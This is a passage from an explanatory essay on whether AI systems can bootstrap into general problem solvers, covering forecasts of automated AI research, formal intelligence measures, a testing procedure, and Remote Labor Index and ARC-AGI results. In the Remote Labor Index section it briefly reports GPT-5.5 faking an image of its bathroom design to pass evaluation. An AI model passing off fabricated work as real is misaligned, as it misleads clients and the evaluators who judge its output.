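A developer could test this more directly by giving successive models the same computing budget and human help, having each improve a training method, and measuring the gains. If newer models make larger gains from the same starting method, they are better researchers. If each model also makes larger gains when it starts from its predecessor's result, their improvement as researchers more than offsets diminishing returns. In a failing loop, the developer would see more code, more experiments and higher reported productivity, but the resulting models would improve no faster.

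### Forecasts

The forecasts go well beyond these measurements and differ by years. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data. It has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. Pachocki says an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

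METR's *Notes* include a slower forecast from February 2026. Kwa reduced the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The forecast predates most of this year's acceleration, which researchers had also underestimated. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the faster forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that, on real work, AI completes much shorter tasks than those forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted. This weakens any forecast that uses a benchmark trend to predict when AI can run a research project, though AI could still greatly help the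 people who run one.

### Many services instead of one learner

The indirect route could lead to a large collection of specialised services rather than a single general learner. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) expected AI to automate AI development and thought this would be the result. One service might propose designs, another train them and another test them. If a hospital needed a program to read a new kind of scan, these services would develop one that did only that job.

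The development services can also improve one another, so progress can accelerate without any one system rewriting itself. The collection as a whole has general capability because it can produce a service for almost any new task. No single service needs broad abilities or long-term goals, and people can decide which services to develop. This process is more like bootstrapping a compiler than like Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI that rewrites itself.

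The main reply is that a general agent would do better in competition. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system which chooses its own actions can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing time, and so learns faster than one that waits for instructions. Users also save effort when they can hand over a whole job without first dividing it into services. Many jobs are hard to divide in advance because later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones.

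Developers have mostly moved away from Drexler's narrow components since 2019. The same language model can now write code, prove theorems and control a robot, though specialised models are still better at precise movements. His description of the overall system has proved more accurate. Companies run these broad models as many separate agents with limited tasks, and at Anthropic people still direct most of the research, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon account for more of it.

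## Judging whether the result is a general problem solver

AI development could lead to one broad learner or a large collection of services. To judge whether either is a general problem solver, we need to know how many kinds of problem it can solve and how much of that ability it built for itself. Two well-known formal definitions of intelligence treat built-in ability very differently.

### Reward in every computable environment

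Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. In their framework, an environment sends an agent observations and rewards, and the agent replies with actions. A game, an exam and a job can all be environments. The total reward in any one of them can't exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π is

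Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a very simple learner that remembers which actions were rewarded and usually repeats them would score higher, because it could exploit regularities in a huge number of environments.

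The measure rewards breadth and, to some extent, fast learning, since a slow learner misses rewards. But it ignores computing time, so an agent that searched through programs for centuries before each action would not score lower for it. It also gives an ability the same credit whether the agent learned it or its builders programmed it.

Nobody can calculate the exact value, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. A builder also has a practical reason to doubt the weights, because a company's accounts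 take far more bits to describe than a coin-guessing game, so being good at accounting would hardly affect the score.

### Skill for the information used

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objected that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

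skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures everything except skill as a share of the information in the task's shortest solution:

- Priors are the share that the system already contains at the start. This covers all relevant built-in knowledge, not just the probabilities that a search gives to candidate programs.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
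- Generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing if someone had the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

If the builders put the whole solution to a task into the system, the task's generalisation difficulty is zero, so the system scores zero on it however well it performs.

In a toy example with invented numbers, two systems face the same ten tasks, each with a shortest solution of 100 bits. The first system has a large hand-built library that already contains 80 of those bits, and it gets the remaining 20 from training. The second starts with 10 bits and gets 90 from training. Each solved task counts as a skill of 1, and each failure as 0.

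| | Large hand-built library | Small seed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score per solved task | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Average over all ten tasks | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The system with the library solves more tasks than the small seed but scores less than a third as high on Chollet's measure. If the small seed needed twice as much experience, its average would fall to about 0.16, which is still higher than the library system's. The library is the better choice for a company that wants these ten jobs done, but the small seed is better at learning by that measure.

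Chollet's measure also depends on shortest programs, so it is impossible to calculate exactly. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar built-in knowledge, and listing that knowledge in full. He doesn't count built-in learning strategies against a system, because he considers them part of its intelligence, though he admits that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategies is unclear. It is especially unclear in a language model, because the same weights hold both.

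*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) suggests that the everyday idea of intelligence may cover more than efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Efficient learning is the more relevant part for a claim of bootstrapping, because such a claim is about what a system adds to its seed.

### A procedure for checking the claim

A builder can't calculate either formula for a real agent but can still test for breadth and for the contribution of the seed:

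1. List everything in the seed, including the model, the prompts, the installed software and the tasks used for building. This prevents the builder from counting a supplied ability as a discovery. The Yunjue Agent's prompt, for example, had named some of the tools that the agent later "spontaneously" wrote.
2. Run the seed alone, with the same computing budget as the full system. This rules out a gain that comes only from extra attempts or longer reasoning.
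3. Run the seed with the tools it built, on new tasks. Comparing this with the previous run shows what the tools add.
4. Run the seed with tools that people built. If these help and the system's own don't, the tasks weren't the problem. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) found such a gap even when models could search the web while writing skills, with the better of its web-using skill writers still about 14 points behind human-curated skills.
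5. Swap the underlying model, with and without the tools. This separates the model's contribution from theirs, and shows whether the tools work with only one model.
6. Test kinds of task that were absent from the building phase. This rules out tools that fit only familiar work.
7. Report the gain on each benchmark separately, so that one large gain can't pass for a general one.
8. Count every human intervention and all the costs, including failed runs. This rules out a system that works only because someone keeps repairing it, as Lenat did with EURISKO every morning.

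The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's ideas. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example of why the sixth step matters. Researchers designed a harness around a few of the benchmark's games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these games, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

Suppose an agent has built 50 tools while working on invoices and web research, and its developers announce that its average score has risen from 40% to 50%. The table below gives invented results for the procedure, as the percentage of tasks solved. The agent did not use timetables or laboratory data when building the tools.

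| Run | Invoices | Web research | Timetables | Laboratory data | Average | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone, normal budget | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 | $0.50 |
| Seed alone, larger budget | 44 | 54 | 33 | 41 | 43 | $0.80 |
| Seed with its own tools | 70 | 56 | 34 | 40 | 50 | $0.80 |
| Seed with human-built tools | 74 | 62 | 46 | 58 | 60 | $0.80 |
| Second model alone | 55 | 60 | 45 | 48 | 52 | $0.80 |
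| Second model with the first model's tools | 77 | 61 | 46 | 48 | 58 | $0.80 |

Three of the ten points come from the larger budget and seven from the tools. Scores on invoices rose by 26 points with equal budgets, which adds 6.5 points to the average, nearly all of the gain from tools. On the two new kinds of task, the agent's tools made no difference on average. Human-built tools raised those scores by 13 and 17 points, so better tools could have helped.

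The second model does better without any tools than the first does with them. It also gains 22 points on invoices when it uses the first model's tools, so the tools are useful to another model. The agent has therefore built good invoice software but has not become a more general problem solver. If the log also records that people stepped in 12 times, nine of them to fix the invoice reader, those people deserve part of the credit for the software.

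A builder also has to run enough tasks. With 100 tasks of each kind, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance and the 13-point gain would be uncertain.

The building phase also has to be long enough. Bek and colleagues note that skills might help more if an agent kept them, tested them and corrected them over many tasks, which their 12-turn finance experiment didn't allow. Repeating the procedure after each round of building would show whether the system's gains are growing, shrinking or spreading to new kinds of work.

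### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance work, using 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Most came from professionals on freelance platforms. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the brief and the client's files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as being at least as good as the professional's.

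The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores from November:

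| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Agents can therefore now complete a large share of these projects to a professional standard, though fewer than half. The rise doesn't measure bootstrapping, because by July the organisers had given the agents a better harness, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work. These runs correspond to the seed with human-built tools, and the improvement since 2025 comes from the tools and budgets as well as the models. The harness alone can make a difference. In the original test, GPT-5 passed on 1.7% of projects when it used a command line and 0.8% when it used the computer through its screen.

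The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, managing a team or doing anything physical. It also leaves out results that take time to judge, such as whether a website rises in search rankings. Each project is separate, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent learns from one to the next. And a single percentage doesn't show which kinds of work an agent can do. In July, agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

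Human judges are also hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match people's decisions about older models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at most about a third of the projects it accepted were acceptable to people. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its bathroom design. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model, which was crude.

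### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The 2025 version uses harder rules in the same format.

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of simple games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. At least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it completely without having seen it before.

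The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. This approximates part of Chollet's measure, using actions in place of experience.

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, in per cent, from September to November 2026:

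| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, took fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But its score depended heavily on the harness. It got at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and shortened long conversations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so comparisons between models need some care.

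In another setup, Astra could run code, and it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, and a third to predict the patrols' movements. Astra was building tools in an unfamiliar setting, and each one extended what it could plan. But it got 99.9% in the main test without this setup, so it didn't need these programs to solve nearly all the games.

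ARC-AGI-3 is also a poor test of whether tools carry over from one game to another. The designers wanted every game to be new, so they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. DreamCoder uses its compression rule to find this kind of overlap, so the designers removed much of what a shared library could exploit.

The number of actions also measures only the experience a system gains during the test, not its pretraining, computing power or practice on similar games. The foundation thinks developers had trained their models on a lot of material like the first two benchmarks, perhaps by accident. Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's numbering of colours without being given it. Such training might explain why Inkling 2 Small nearly matches Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first two benchmarks but falls far behind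 on the third, though other differences between the models could too.

Under Chollet's 2019 rule, a system with much more built-in knowledge than a person shouldn't take such a test. The defence is that most of what a language model knows is irrelevant to these games, and his formula barely penalises irrelevant knowledge. Using that knowledge is still expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they completed it.

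The games are also much tidier than most real problems. They have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

### Are coding agents already general?

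In *Among the Agents*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a policy writer argues that coding agents already meet "some definitions" of AGI. Within a month, the writer had used them to automate invoices, track proposed state laws on AI, simulate hydrological systems, predict corn yields and replicate three machine-learning papers. Unlike the General Problem Solver (GPS), the agents themselves wrote most of the routines they needed.

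This is one user's account of jobs that the user chose and directed, and the corn predictions had not yet been checked against a harvest. But later results strengthen the argument. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what the goal is. It therefore sets up its own problem space, as a general problem solver has to. This ability and the range of jobs they can do give the best agents a good claim to be called general problem solvers, at least for work on a computer. Their failures at handling objects and at more than half of the freelance projects show that they are still far from matching people at everything.

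The other reading is that the generality comes from the pretrained model. Every model in the ARC-AGI table can write in the same programming languages, yet their scores on the games range from 2.6% to 100%, so the language can't explain the difference. Two other results support this reading. In the 49-line seed experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had most of its final score before it built anything, and in LLM-in-Sandbox, access to a computer made the smallest model worse at mathematics.

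*ARC-AGI-3* explains this by arguing that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. People supplied most of that knowledge and built many of the checks. The paper also said in April that such models had limited ability to handle new fields. Later results on private games have made that claim out of date, at least for small worlds with clear rules. Solving new games shows that a model can adapt, but it doesn't show where that ability came from.

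Both readings can be right, because a coding agent may be a general problem solver without having bootstrapped itself into one.

If generality comes mainly from pretraining, an agent that keeps building tools around the same frozen model should soon stop gaining new kinds of ability, and further breadth should come mostly from new models. If tool-building can produce generality, the agent should keep extending its range. The Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 can't show which is true, because neither compares an agent before and after a long period of building its own tools. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.
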